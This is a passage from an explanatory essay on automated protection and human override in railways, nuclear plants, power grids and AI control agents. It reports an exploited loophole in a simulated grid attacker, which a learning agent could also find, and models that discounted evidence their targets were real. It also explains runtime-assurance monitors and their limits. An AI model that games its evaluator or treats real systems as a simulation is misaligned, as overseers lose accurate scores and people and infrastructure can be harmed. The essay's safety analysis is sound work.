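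- **The search program.** Engineers had also written a program to find circuits that lost trains. It looked for sections that became vacant less than three seconds after the next one became occupied. Even a four-car train, about 300 feet long, needs about 3.5 seconds to pass a point at the Red Line's limit of 59 mph, so a shorter interval means that detection failed. The engineers recommended running the program monthly, but Metro had no records showing that anyone did.

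Tyson (2010) quoted the NTSB's chair, Deborah Hersman, as saying, "Metro was on a collision course long before this accident." Metro could have prevented the collision without understanding the obscure electrical fault, because a test in the middle of the section would have given it enough reason to take the circuit out of service.

### Fifteen years of manual driving

After the collision, Metro switched all its trains to manual driving. This kept the train protection system that had sent the false command and removed only automatic driving, which had worked as designed. A manually driven train still takes its maximum speed from the track circuits, which can still fail to detect a train ahead. The change helped mainly because a stationary train no longer started by itself. An operator had to decide to accelerate, and was probably more attentive while driving than while supervising automatic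 driving.

Metro also began running its search program twice a day, and the NTSB recommended that Metro remove every track-circuit module of the type that had failed.

#### The return to automatic operation

Metro restored automatic driving one group of lines at a time. It first received permission, for the Red Line, on December 9, 2024, according to the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Single Tracking Automatic Train Operation Inspection* (2025), and began using automatic driving there six days later. In April 2025 the commission, which oversees Metro's safety independently, refused to allow it on other lines because trains were missing their stopping points, according to WTOP's *Metro gets approval to expand automation to Green and Yellow Lines* (2025). The commission reversed that decision in May. Automatic driving resumed on the Green and Yellow lines on May 23 and on the remaining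 lines, the Blue, Orange and Silver, on June 15.

Operators remain in the cab. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Metro does not use automatic mode in bad weather, when trains in both directions share one track, or when people are working on the line.

Metro's main safety argument concerned trains that pass red signals. *ATO Update* (Sundaram, 2025), a presentation by a Metro official, reported none on the Red Line since the relaunch and three on the lines still under manual control. A difference in this direction is expected, because automatic driving does not depend on an operator noticing a signal, but three incidents are too few to establish much. If the Red Line carried a quarter of the traffic, three randomly placed incidents would all fall on other lines 42% of the time.

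The presentation also forecast savings of about $7 million a year once all lines ran automatically at their design speeds. Railway Age's *WMATA Restores ATO to All Lines* reported that end-to-end trips on the Red Line had become eight minutes shorter.

#### Missed stopping points

The main problem since automatic operation returned has been station overruns, in which a train stops beyond the end of the platform or misses the station. The automatic system uses coils between the rails to measure the distance to a stop, starting about 2,700 feet before the middle of the platform. Trains' *DC Metrorail still seeking cause of automated operation overruns* (2025) reported 273 overruns on the Red Line by June 10, 2025. The Green and Yellow lines had 25 in their first ten days, ten fewer than the Red Line after its relaunch.

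Operators caused some overruns by pressing a "station stop cancel button", which overrides the automatic stop, according to WTOP's *Metro’s early tests of automated trains are positive* (2025). The cars or the trackside equipment caused others, and Metro updated the software on its newest trains.

In June 2025 Metro said that automatic operation had caused "no safety issues", according to Mass Transit's *WMATA begins automatic train operation on entire rail system* (2025). Its regulator, the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission, disagrees. In its *Annual Report on WMSC Operations* (2026), the commission describes a "marked increase" in overruns and warns that a train could strike workers beyond the platform, or that passengers might be unable to get out in an emergency. Overruns rose again after the last three lines switched to automatic operation. The commission has approved automatic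 operation line by line, and expects Metro to deal with the overruns before seeking approval for the whole system.

The regulator's account is more convincing because it includes a hazard that Metro's statement leaves out. But overruns and red signals measure how well trains drive themselves. They don't measure whether the track circuits detect every train, which the circuits failed to do in 2009.

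#### Trains without operators

Washington officials have since advanced a plan that could put the Red Line entirely under computer control. McMurray (2026), in *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human*, reports that the plan would take years and still faces financial and technical obstacles. Supporters point to cities in Europe and Asia that already run unattended trains, and argue that trains should be easier to automate than road vehicles.

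That is a good argument about driving, but it does not settle how much a system should rely on one source of information about where trains are. At Rosslyn and Fort Totten, operators were the last check on three false commands, and they stopped the train in time twice. A railway that removes the operator needs another check that does not depend on the same track circuit.

### Joo Koon, Singapore, 2017

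A newer signalling system in Singapore failed in a similar way on November 15, 2017, when one train ran into another at Joo Koon station. The line was changing from an old signalling system to a new one, and trains passed between the two. The new software surrounded each train with a protective "bubble" that other trains could not enter.

According to Malay Mail (2017), the first train left its depot with this protection, but the software "inadvertently removed" it when the train passed a faulty signalling circuit. Torque describes the circuit as incompatible with the new system. Without the protection, the six-car train registered as having only three cars, so the second train, in automatic mode, used the wrong distance. New Straits Times' *Technical glitch caused collision of SMRT trains* (2017) reported that the second train should have stopped 10.7 metres behind the first. Early reports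 counted 28 people injured, while Land Transport Guru's *Joo Koon Train Collision* gives a later total of 38.

The Land Transport Authority's *Financial penalties imposed on SMRT for two rail incidents* attributes the collision to a fault in the new software's logic. The regulator did not blame the train operator, SMRT. The authorities separated the two signalling systems, and the supplier, Thales, modified the circuit and began correcting the software.

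At Fort Totten a whole train disappeared from the data, and at Joo Koon half of one did. Trains can't physically vanish or shrink, so a separate program that tracks each train's position and length could catch both errors and stop the train behind. But the program would need reliable data to be usable. Metro's track sections produced about 3,000 "wrongly vacant" alarms a week in 2009, and stopping a train for each one would have meant more than 400 stops a day.

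## Power plants: Three Mile Island and the 2025 Iberian blackout

A stopped train is usually safe, but a reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down because its fuel keeps producing heat. Designers therefore automate both the shutdown and the cooling. At Three Mile Island in 1979, both started as intended, but the operators then reduced the cooling. An electricity grid has no safe off state, because switching it off causes a blackout. In Spain and Portugal in 2025, automatic devices disconnected one power plant after another to protect the equipment, and the grid collapsed 27 seconds after the first major disconnection. The agents in both cases followed fixed rules.

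### How a reactor protects itself

Most power reactors are pressurised-water reactors, which keep the water around the fuel under enough pressure to stop it from boiling. Their protection systems typically work as follows.

1. Sensors measure quantities such as the neutron level (which shows the rate of fission) and the pressure, temperature and flow of the coolant. Each important quantity has three or four independent channels, with separate sensors, cables and power supplies.
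2. Each channel compares its reading with a trip threshold, which engineers set well short of the point where damage would begin.
3. The channels vote, and two out of four are typically enough to trip the reactor.
4. Breakers cut the power to the devices that hold the control rods above the core. The rods, which absorb neutrons, fall in within a few seconds and stop the chain reaction.
5. Other thresholds start emergency cooling. Low coolant pressure, for example, starts pumps that force water into the reactor.

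The shutdown is fail-safe because the rods also drop if the power fails. But the emergency cooling pumps need electricity, so plants have diesel generators that start automatically.

A crew facing dozens of alarms needs time to work out what has happened. Many designs therefore include an initial period in which safety does not depend on the operators. The International Atomic Energy Agency's design requirements, SSR-2/1, specify "a justified period of time" without giving a figure. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association sets 30 minutes from the start of the event in its reference levels for existing reactors. Designers who rely on operators acting sooner have to justify it.

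Neither text forbids operators from acting sooner. The IAEA separately requires a design that prevents operators from weakening the protection but does not counteract their correct actions. That is hard to achieve because the system would always have to tell the two kinds of action apart.

### Three Mile Island, March 28, 1979

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, was running at 97% power when the pumps that supplied water to its steam generators stopped. TMIA's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island* puts the first pump failure at 36 seconds after 4 a.m. It reproduces the official account by the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), which the mathematician John Kemeny chaired.

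| Time after the first pump stopped | Automatic equipment | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | The turbine shuts down | – |
| By 8 seconds | A relief valve opens to reduce the pressure, and the control rods drop | – |
| 13 seconds | The relief valve should close but sticks open | A panel light suggests that it has closed |
| 14 seconds | Backup pumps for the steam generators are running | An operator sees this, but misses two lights showing that closed valves block the water |
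| About 2 minutes | Emergency pumps start forcing about 1,000 gallons a minute into the reactor | – |
| About 4½ minutes | – | They stop one emergency pump and cut the other to under 100 gallons a minute |
| 8 minutes | – | They find and open the closed valves |
| 2 hours 22 minutes | – | They close a second valve behind the relief valve, which stops the leak |

The shutdown worked, but the fuel was still producing about 6% of its earlier heat, or roughly 160 megawatts.

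#### Why the operators cut the cooling

The relief valve's light showed only that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off, not the valve's position. The crew reasonably assumed that the valve had closed.

No instrument measured the depth of water over the core either. Operators judged it from the level in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the pressure with a cushion of steam at the top. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressuriser, so the level there rose even as the reactor lost water. The crew had learned in training never to let the pressuriser fill completely, because without the steam cushion a small change in volume can cause a violent change in pressure. They took the rising level to mean that the emergency pumps were adding too much water.

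About 32,000 gallons of coolant, more than a third of the total, escaped in the first 100 minutes, an average of 320 gallons a minute. The automatic flow was about three times that rate, and the flow the operators left running was less than a third of it. The comparison is rough, because more water would have leaked at a higher pressure, but the commission also concluded that the accident would have stayed minor if the crew had left the pumps on. Water no longer covered the top of the core, and later inspections found that about half the core had melted. The containment building kept in most of the radioactive material, and the commission judged mental stress to be the main health effect.

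#### When an override makes things worse

Three Mile Island showed that a human override does not always add safety. An override can stop a necessary activation as well as a needless one, so its value depends on how well the crew can tell them apart.

Suppose a plant's emergency cooling starts 100 times, and only one of those starts is necessary. Each needless start does 0.1 units of harm, while stopping the necessary one does 1,000. The crew can override the system, and they stop 90% of the needless starts but have a 5% chance of stopping the necessary one. On average, their overrides prevent about 9 units of harm (99 × 0.9 × 0.1) and cause 50 (0.05 × 1,000). The plant would be safer without the override, even though the crew decides correctly at least 90% of the time whether or not cooling is needed.

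Defenders of human control reply that poor displays and training caused the error. If better displays and training cut the crew's error rate in real emergencies from 5% to 0.5%, the loss in the example falls to 5 units and the override is worth having. This reply has support from the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which found that deficient training had left the staff unprepared and that equipment failures had helped hide the plant's true condition. Physics Today's *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident* summarises the conclusion as being about people, not equipment, but by "people" the commission also meant the organisations that built, ran and regulated the plant.

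Those organisations had been warned. In September 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, and operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power and was not damaged. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer then urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but it still had not done so when the accident happened 13 months later.

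The reply explains the error well, but it also concedes that an override adds safety only under certain conditions. The NRC set such conditions in April 1979. It told operators of similar plants to leave the emergency pumps running for at least 20 minutes, and until the coolant was at least 50 degrees Fahrenheit below boiling, unless other emergency pumps had taken over. Operators kept the override, but they could no longer use it on the basis of the pressuriser level alone.

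Removing the override would have been a mistake, because no automatic system at the plant could recognise the stuck valve, and a person had to close the valve behind it.

### The Iberian blackout, April 28, 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all grid power. The blackout affected more than 50 million people, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the final report by a panel of 49 European experts. Digital Substation reports unserved demand of 25.6 gigawatts (GW) in Spain and 5.9 GW in Portugal. Restoring the grid took up to 16 hours.

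ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up an expert panel on the 2025 Iberian blackout. In its press briefing slides, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the panel called the blackout the first in Europe to result from excessive voltage.

#### Why the voltage rose

Voltage on a grid depends largely on reactive power, which moves back and forth between the grid and the equipment on it without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, while anything that supplies it, such as a lightly loaded power line, raises the voltage.

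Shortly after noon, power flows on the Spanish grid began to swing. Operators damped the swings by reconnecting lines and reducing exports. This lightened the load on the lines and raised the voltage, though it stayed within Spain's limits. The panel traced the first swing to unstable converters, the electronics that connect solar and wind plants to the grid, in one area of southern Spain. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the Spanish grid operator's own account, points to a single solar plant in the province of Badajoz.

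Three weaknesses left the grid with little means of stopping a further rise.

- **Renewable plants** absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, as Spanish rules required. When they produced less, they absorbed less, whatever the voltage was doing.
- **Conventional plants** had to adjust to the voltage, but several did not absorb as much reactive power as the rules required.
- **Shunt reactors**, coils that absorb reactive power and have nothing to do with nuclear reactors, needed an operator to connect them by hand. Operators had disconnected some of them when the swings pulled the voltage down. At 12:32 p.m. only about 58% of their capacity was connected.

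#### Eighty-four seconds

| Time (p.m.) | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Large renewable plants reduce their output, and some small ones reduce theirs or disconnect | About 0.5 GW from the large plants |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects several plants | 0.355 GW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz disconnect | 0.727 GW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect | 0.928 GW |
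| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of the European grid | More plants disconnect |
| 12:33:21 | The remaining alternating-current lines to France disconnect | – |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops, and the system collapses | All remaining generation |

The usual figure for the initial loss, 2.5 GW, combines about 0.5 GW of reduced output with 2 GW of sudden disconnections. The disconnections took 21 seconds.

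Each disconnection raised the voltage because the plant stopped absorbing reactive power and the lines that had carried its output became more lightly loaded. By Red Eléctrica's account, the plants behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power. When they disconnected, the voltage at that point on the 400-kilovolt (kV) grid rose from below 418 kV to 424 kV.

Whether such a rise spreads depends on its size and the spacing of the plants' limits. In an invented example, plants disconnect at 435, 437, 439 kV and so on, and the voltage reaches 435 kV. If each disconnection adds 3 kV, losing the first plant raises the voltage to 438 kV, which disconnects the second, and eventually all the plants disconnect. If each adds only 1 kV, the voltage stops at 436 kV and the grid loses one plant.

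Spain allowed up to 435 kV on this part of the grid, compared with 420 kV in Portugal. Some plants had to stay connected only up to 435 kV, so for them there was no margin between the highest permitted voltage and the voltage above which they were allowed to disconnect.

The last automatic defence was load shedding, which cuts off customers when too little generation makes the grid's frequency fall. It worked as designed, but the panel found that it could not have stopped the collapse. Red Eléctrica adds that the load shedding raised the voltage further, because cutting off customers leaves lines lightly loaded. The direct-current link, which operators had set to a constant flow to calm the earlier swings, kept sending 1 GW to France while the grid was running out of power.

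Nobody in a control room could have intervened in those seconds. After the swings, Red Eléctrica had asked for another gas-fired plant to help control the voltage, but the plant needed an hour and a half to start. *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of the final report, shows that the formal scale for classifying grid incidents counts excessive voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds. In Spain it lasted 16 seconds, too short to count as a violation.

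#### Were the disconnections correct?

A plant that disconnects at a dangerous voltage acts correctly in the sense that it protects expensive equipment. But the panel found that some plants that disconnected on April 28 had set their protection below the limits in the rules, and that some disconnected instantly when a short delay would have let a brief spike pass.

The Granada transformer's protection measured the voltage on the plants' 220-kV side, while the 400-kV side was at 417.9 kV, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. Red Eléctrica calls the disconnection incorrect because the voltage at the point of connection was within limits. It also infers that the owner had left the transformer on a setting suited to the earlier low voltage, which made the voltage on the plants' side too high. If so, the protection responded correctly to a real overvoltage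 that the transformer's owner could have avoided.

Investigators may never learn why some other plants disconnected. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's statement that owners could not explain certain disconnections because they had no fault recordings.

#### The dispute over responsibility

The panel did not assign legal responsibility. According to pv magazine, the panel's findings spread the blame among Red Eléctrica, the power plants and the regulations. The parties disagree sharply about who was at fault.

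Red Eléctrica argues that conventional plants failed to control the voltage and that other plants disconnected when they should not have. It lists 12 successive failures and notes that engineers design grids to survive one, or sometimes two. This count makes the event look more unlikely than it was, because most of the later failures had the same cause, rising voltage, just as one fault can disable every channel of a voting system.

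The large utilities blame Red Eléctrica for the blackout. The president of their association, Aelec, said the grid operator had ignored earlier warnings and had run the grid that day with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation, the large rotating machines that can control voltage, according to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026). One of Red Eléctrica's decisions supports the complaint. Gouverneur (2025) reports in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* that a generating unit in Andalusia became unavailable the evening before. Red Eléctrica replaced it overnight but decided in the morning that it needed no replacement for the rest of the day.

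Accounts of the Spanish government's inquiry, which was published in June 2025, differ. IET's *Poor planning by grid operator REE blamed for April blackout* presents the findings as mainly criticism of the grid operator, while the summary by Agora Energiewende, a German think tank, also lists power plants that responded incorrectly or disconnected too early.

Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report that politicians argued about renewable energy and Spain's plan to close its nuclear plants. ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, said the problem was voltage control, not renewables, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026). The evidence mostly supports Cortinas. Modern solar and wind plants can adjust to the voltage, but Spanish rules did not require them to. The panel also found in simulations that more inertia, the steadying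 effect of heavy rotating machines, would not have kept Spain's grid synchronized with the rest of Europe's. Still, many of the plants that disconnected were renewable, and Spain had added renewable plants faster than it had updated its rules.

The Spanish regulator, CNMC, has opened about fifty cases. It expects to close them in March 2027 and is leaving Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026). In June 2026, Economía Digital's *El relevo de Cani Fernández en la CNMC deja en el aire* (2026) put the possible fines at €558 million. In early December, the regulator was preparing the first proposed penalties, which are for minor infringements and have a maximum of €600,000, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026). These penalties are little evidence of who caused the blackout, because the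 most serious accusations are still open. They include cases against Red Eléctrica's parent company, Redeia, and the utility Iberdrola, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026).

The courts may reach their own conclusions about the blackout. The oil company Repsol is seeking €120 million from Red Eléctrica and the distribution companies of three utilities for damage at five industrial sites, according to Euronews' *Repsol sues Spanish power firms for €120m over 2025 blackout* (2026).

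Plants that disconnected too early are partly responsible for setting off the cascade, but a grid should survive a few badly adjusted plants. This one could not because of its narrow voltage margin, its manual shunt reactors and the rules for renewable plants, all of which were the responsibility of Red Eléctrica and the authorities. CNMC is in an awkward position because it approves the voltage control procedure, and on the day of the blackout it had not yet approved Red Eléctrica's proposal to require more plants to control voltage.

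### One protective action or many

At Three Mile Island, one organisation had designed the protection for the whole plant. Dropping the control rods reduced the danger throughout the reactor at once, and the emergency pumps cooled the same core. The automatic actions all had the same purpose, and the harm came from interrupting them.

On the Iberian grid, each protective device served the narrower purpose of saving its owner's equipment. Under the activation rule, the owner of a solar plant weighs the cost of damaged equipment against a few minutes of lost sales, but not the rise in voltage that disconnecting causes for everyone else. Each disconnection can therefore be right for the owner while all of them together bring down the grid that every owner needs. Norman had expected conflicts between agents from different makers, but these devices could do this without conflicting, because they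 all did the same thing for the same reason.

Automatic disconnection can also protect neighboring grids and the plants that disconnect. The lines to France and Morocco cut out, which kept the collapse from spreading and meant those countries could then help restart Spain. The four Spanish nuclear units that disconnected in the final seconds could shut down and rely on their own emergency power, but their disconnection also took away the last of the grid's supply.

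The panel recommends keeping the automatic equipment but changing how it works together. It says renewable plants should respond to the voltage, shunt reactors should connect automatically, Spain should keep to the 420-kV limit, and grid operators should check plants' protection settings. The panel also wants every unexpected disconnection to be routinely investigated. An investigation might have helped on the day of the blackout, because two transformers supplying the railways near Zaragoza had disconnected soon after 11 a.m. as the voltage rose. Red Eléctrica later described this as a prelude to the blackout.

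### Learned AI at nuclear plants

As of 2025, no operator was publicly known to have put learned AI in control of a commercial power reactor. Plants were using it for office work and maintenance. In 2024, Pacific Gas and Electric announced a generative AI tool for searching technical documents at Diablo Canyon, in California. Idaho National Laboratory has worked with the owner of the Salem plant on machine learning that predicts faults in cooling-water pumps. Research reactors allow bolder experiments, but Purdue University's tests of machine learning on data from PUR-1, a small training reactor with digital controls, have also been mainly about monitoring.

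If learned AI is ever used to adjust a power reactor's output, the fixed-rule protection system could limit the damage from its mistakes by shutting the reactor down automatically, much as a railway interlocking blocks an unsafe route. The protection system would need its own sensors, and thresholds that the AI could not change. A shutdown would protect the reactor but not necessarily the grid. If ten 1-GW reactors used the same learned controller and it made the same mistake in all of them, they could shut down together, and the grid would lose four times as much generation as Spain lost before its grid collapsed.

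## AI agents for power grids, railways and industrial plants

The autopilots, brakes and reactor trips in the earlier cases follow rules engineers wrote, while a learned agent gets its behaviour from training. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's outputs score well on examples or in a simulator. Researchers are testing such agents for the control rooms of power grids and railways, and a few of the agents already run industrial equipment.

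### What training changes

An engineer can read the logic of a function like MCAS and work out what it will do when a sensor fails, although Boeing did not do this thoroughly. Nobody can predict a large learned model's behavior by reading its numbers in this way, so developers find out how it behaves mainly by testing it. Tests cover only the conditions that somebody thought to include.

The main danger is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in training and in use. Suppose an agent was trained on a grid whose voltage always stayed between 390 and 420 kilovolts. At 440 kilovolts it will still issue a command, but nothing in its training ensures that the command makes sense. Records of past operation may contain no examples of the conditions that matter most. An agent trained on European blackouts before 2025, for instance, would have had no examples caused by excessive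 voltage. A simulator can supply missing cases, provided its designers thought of them and modelled them correctly.

Fixed-rule software can also fail in situations its designers did not foresee, as the NATS flight-plan software did. But engineers could trace that failure to a missing rule and add one. Correcting a learned agent usually means retraining it, which can change its behaviour in other situations.

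Two kinds of learned agent are candidates for this work. One is the reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator. At each step it receives measurements, picks an action and gets a reward, which is a number defined by its designers. For example, the reward might be high when every power line is within its limit. Training makes the actions that led to high total rewards more likely. The trained agent can choose an action very quickly, but only for the task and from the set of actions it trained on.

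A language-model agent is built on a model trained on huge amounts of text, and acts by calling software tools such as a database or a grid simulator. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a basic loop in which the agent observes the current state, reasons about it, acts through a tool, and stores the result in memory before the next round. The agent can take on tasks it was not specifically trained for, but it can also invent facts, and an early error can spread through the later steps.

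*Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems* (2026) describes a test that grades grid-planning tasks by the number of operations they require, from zero to six. If an agent got each operation right 95% of the time and never caught its own mistakes, it would complete a six-operation task correctly about 74% of the time.

### AI4REALNET

AI4REALNET is an EU research project on AI for electricity grids, railways and air traffic control. Its partners include the French and Dutch grid operators and the German and Swiss railways. Bessa's *AINETUS* gives the project's budget as about €4 million and its end date as March 2027. The EU's official summary, CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, lists three levels of control.

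1. **Full human control.** People make the decisions, and AI may assist them.
2. **Co-learning.** People and AI work on decisions together and learn from each other. Either can suggest a solution for the other to check.
3. **Full AI control.** The AI acts by itself. On a railway, it would detect a problem, choose new routes and carry them out, while supervisors review its performance and adjust settings such as which trains get priority.

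The railway example comes from *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (2025), an article by project members Mussi, Metelli and colleagues. They also want final decisions to remain under human supervision. At the third level, people can supervise only by setting the rules and reviewing the results, because the trains have already moved. Mussi and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open question how far human oversight is feasible.

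The project tests its agents in three open-source simulators: Grid2Op for power grids, Flatland for railways and BlueSky for air traffic. Its evaluation plan has 12 scenarios and 62 indicators, which cover the operators' workload and trust as well as technical performance. Other programs simulate cyberattacks and equipment failures to test how well an agent recovers.

### A switching decision, step by step

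Power in a grid divides among all the available routes according to their reactance, the alternating-current counterpart of resistance, so an operator cannot send it down a chosen line. But the operator can change how it divides by connecting or disconnecting a line, which is often cheaper than changing which power stations run.

In an invented example, a power station sends 200 megawatts (MW) to a town by two routes, one through substation A and the other through substation B. A cross line joins A and B. The lines from the station to B and from A to the town have twice the reactance of the other three.

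| Line | Limit | Load with the cross line connected | Load with the cross line disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station to A | 110 MW | 120 MW (109%) | 100 MW (91%) |
| Station to B | 110 MW | 80 MW (73%) | 100 MW (91%) |
| A to town | 110 MW | 80 MW (73%) | 100 MW (91%) |
| B to town | 130 MW | 120 MW (92%) | 100 MW (77%) |
| A to B (cross line) | 60 MW | 40 MW (67%) | 0 |

1. The agent detects that the line from the station to A is overloaded. Protection equipment will disconnect that line if the overload lasts 15 minutes.
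2. It proposes disconnecting the cross line. The two routes then have equal reactance, so the power divides evenly.
3. A simulator calculates the load on every line for the next ten minutes. None exceeds 91% of its limit.
4. The agent has permission to act alone if every line stays below 95%, so it disconnects the cross line.

Now suppose demand will rise to 220 MW within those ten minutes. Each route would then carry 110 MW, and three lines would be at their limits. The proposal fails the 95% test, so the agent asks an operator, who could also start a gas turbine near the town.

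Mussi and colleagues define the "last time to decide" as the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If the deadline is 15 minutes away and the turbine takes ten minutes to start, the operator has to decide within five. If an agent spends four of those minutes searching for its own solution, the operator has one minute left to decide.

The check in step 3 also assumes that nothing else fails. If the line from the station to A failed after the switch, the other route would have to carry all 200 MW, which is 182% of the limit on its first line. Grid operators therefore plan for the loss of any one element. An agent's simulator would have to repeat its calculation with each line removed in turn, and a proposal that failed any of these checks would go to a person.

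### Grid results, and a loophole

The project's 2026 grid challenge used a simulated network with 118 connection points, 186 lines and 62 generators. Each scenario covered a week in five-minute steps. A simulated attacker disconnected lines without warning, with attempts scheduled about every 32 hours in each of three regions. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the five top-ranked entries.

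Much like the agent in the example, their controller generates candidate actions, simulates their effects over ten minutes, and compares them by congestion, wasted renewable power and the cost of changing generators' output. In the final test, it kept the grid running for the whole week in 189 of 208 scenarios. In the team's own tests, it completed 706 of 764 scenarios, compared with 152 for a controller that did nothing. It made 99% of its challenge decisions in under 0.77 seconds.

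The controller makes its decisions without any learned rule. The team had tried adding learned components, but the one that proposed actions brought no detectable improvement, the best one for ranking actions only matched the hand-designed method, and the one that chose actions directly did worse after training than before. The team limits this conclusion to the models it tested, and learned agents have won earlier competitions in the same series. But Marchesini (2026), in *MARL2Grid-TR*, found that current methods for training several agents together struggle under realistic grid conditions. For now, there is a stronger case for searching with a simulator than for learned grid control.

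Part of the controller's success came from a loophole in the simulated attacker, which cancelled an attempt if any of the lines it could target in that region was already disconnected. The controller therefore tried to keep one of these lines disconnected in each region. When the team switched this tactic off in its own tests, attacks rose from 62 to 2,378, and the controller completed 679 scenarios instead of 706.

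That rule does not apply to storms, and a grid with lines out of service has fewer spare routes for power. People designed and disclosed this tactic, but a reinforcement-learning agent could find the same loophole by trial and error, and its developers might notice only a higher score.

### Rescheduling trains

*Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues, 2026), funded by AI4REALNET, describes agents trained to reschedule trains after breakdowns. Each simulated train has its own agent with two learned policies. One decides when the train enters the network, and the other decides at each junction whether it follows its planned path, takes another or stops. The team separated these decisions because a train departs only once but makes many routing choices, so a single policy would get little practice at departures. Both policies learned by imitating a search program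 that tried out possible continuations.

The team tested the agents with 7 to 80 trains, in 50 random scenarios at each of five levels. With 80 trains, about half reached their destinations, and on average no more than four ended up in a deadlock, permanently blocking each other. The team reports that its method got nearly twice as many trains to their destinations as earlier methods did. With 7 or 10 trains, however, a conventional planning program had the highest success rate.

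The comparison at high density probably favours the new method. All trains ran at the same speed, which put about 64 of the 80 on the network at once. Two of the competing methods were built and tested for mixed speeds, which reduce that number to about 46. The agents also had perfect communication, which no railway can guarantee.

The departure policy gave one encouraging result on distribution shift. It was trained on scenarios with 10, 20 and 50 trains, and when given 80, it held many back instead of jamming the network. But only the amount of traffic changed, so the result is weak evidence of how the agents would handle an unfamiliar kind of failure.

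Flatland lets only one train occupy each piece of track, so a poor choice causes delay or deadlock but no collision. On a real railway, the interlocking would have to prevent collisions.

### Runtime assurance

Grids and chemical plants often have no equivalent of an interlocking that can check each command against a simple rule. Runtime assurance is a more general way to use an agent that nobody can fully verify. A simple monitor, which engineers can verify, tracks the system while the agent controls it. If the system comes too close to a state from which it could not recover, the monitor switches control to a proven backup. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed an early version, called Simplex, in the 1990s.

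The recoverable region, R, is the set of states from which the backup can still keep the system safe. The agent may stay in control as long as

**every state reachable from x within time Δ is in R,**

where x is the present state and Δ is the time until the monitor's next check. Otherwise the backup takes over now. The monitor does not need to predict what the agent will do, because the condition covers the worst command it could give.

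For example, suppose a learned agent controls the flow into a chemical tank that overflows at 300 centimetres. The level can rise by at most 2 centimetres a second. The backup closes the inlet valve steadily over ten seconds, during which the level can rise 10 centimetres. The monitor checks every five seconds, and the agent could add 10 centimetres before the next check. The monitor must therefore hand control to the backup once the level exceeds 300 − 10 − 10 = 280 centimetres, however sensible the agent's commands appear.

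This guarantee depends on the sensor's accuracy. If the sensor reads 25 centimetres too low, the true level is already 305 centimetres when the display shows 280, and the tank has overflowed. Several sensors would help, as long as they don't share a fault.

The guarantee also requires engineers to know the recoverable region. A tank has one level and one valve, but whether a grid can recover depends on thousands of lines, generators and protective devices. In Spain, some plants had set their protection to disconnect at lower voltages than the rules specified. A monitor that relied on the official limits would have treated some unrecoverable states as recoverable. A grid also needs a backup that can keep it running.

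Auto-GCAS shows that this approach can work well under the right conditions. It monitors the human pilot as the unverified controller, and its terrain map and well-understood pull-up maneuver clearly define its recoverable region. Al-Refai and colleagues surveyed AI agents in four fields, including power systems, and found that designs in all four seldom included such monitors. They also found no adequate safety guarantees for conditions unlike those in training.

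### Language models and safety decisions

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* gives the most direct official advice on AI in physical systems. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published it in December 2025 with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia and five more countries. Operational technology means the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. The agencies write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because it may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can present operators with plausible but false information.

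The agencies are more open to other uses. Smaller predictive models typically run close to the equipment, and some industrial controllers already use them for tasks such as detecting anomalies and balancing loads. Language models typically run in business systems and use data exported from the plant. The agencies recommend several limits on AI near the controls.

- Plants should limit active control by AI unless a human is involved in the decisions, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.
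- Operators should set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control.
- The control network should send data out to the AI without giving it permanent access back in.

All of this guidance is voluntary, and it does not spell out which decisions count as safety decisions, which can be hard to judge. On the Washington Metro, nobody acted on a work order for a faulty track circuit before the fatal collision. Ranking such orders is office work, but a language model that ranked that one too low could have had the same result.

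Telling a model where it is operating is also an unreliable safeguard. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) reported that some Anthropic models that had been told they were in a simulation discounted evidence that the systems they could reach were real.

#### Checking the action instead of the agent

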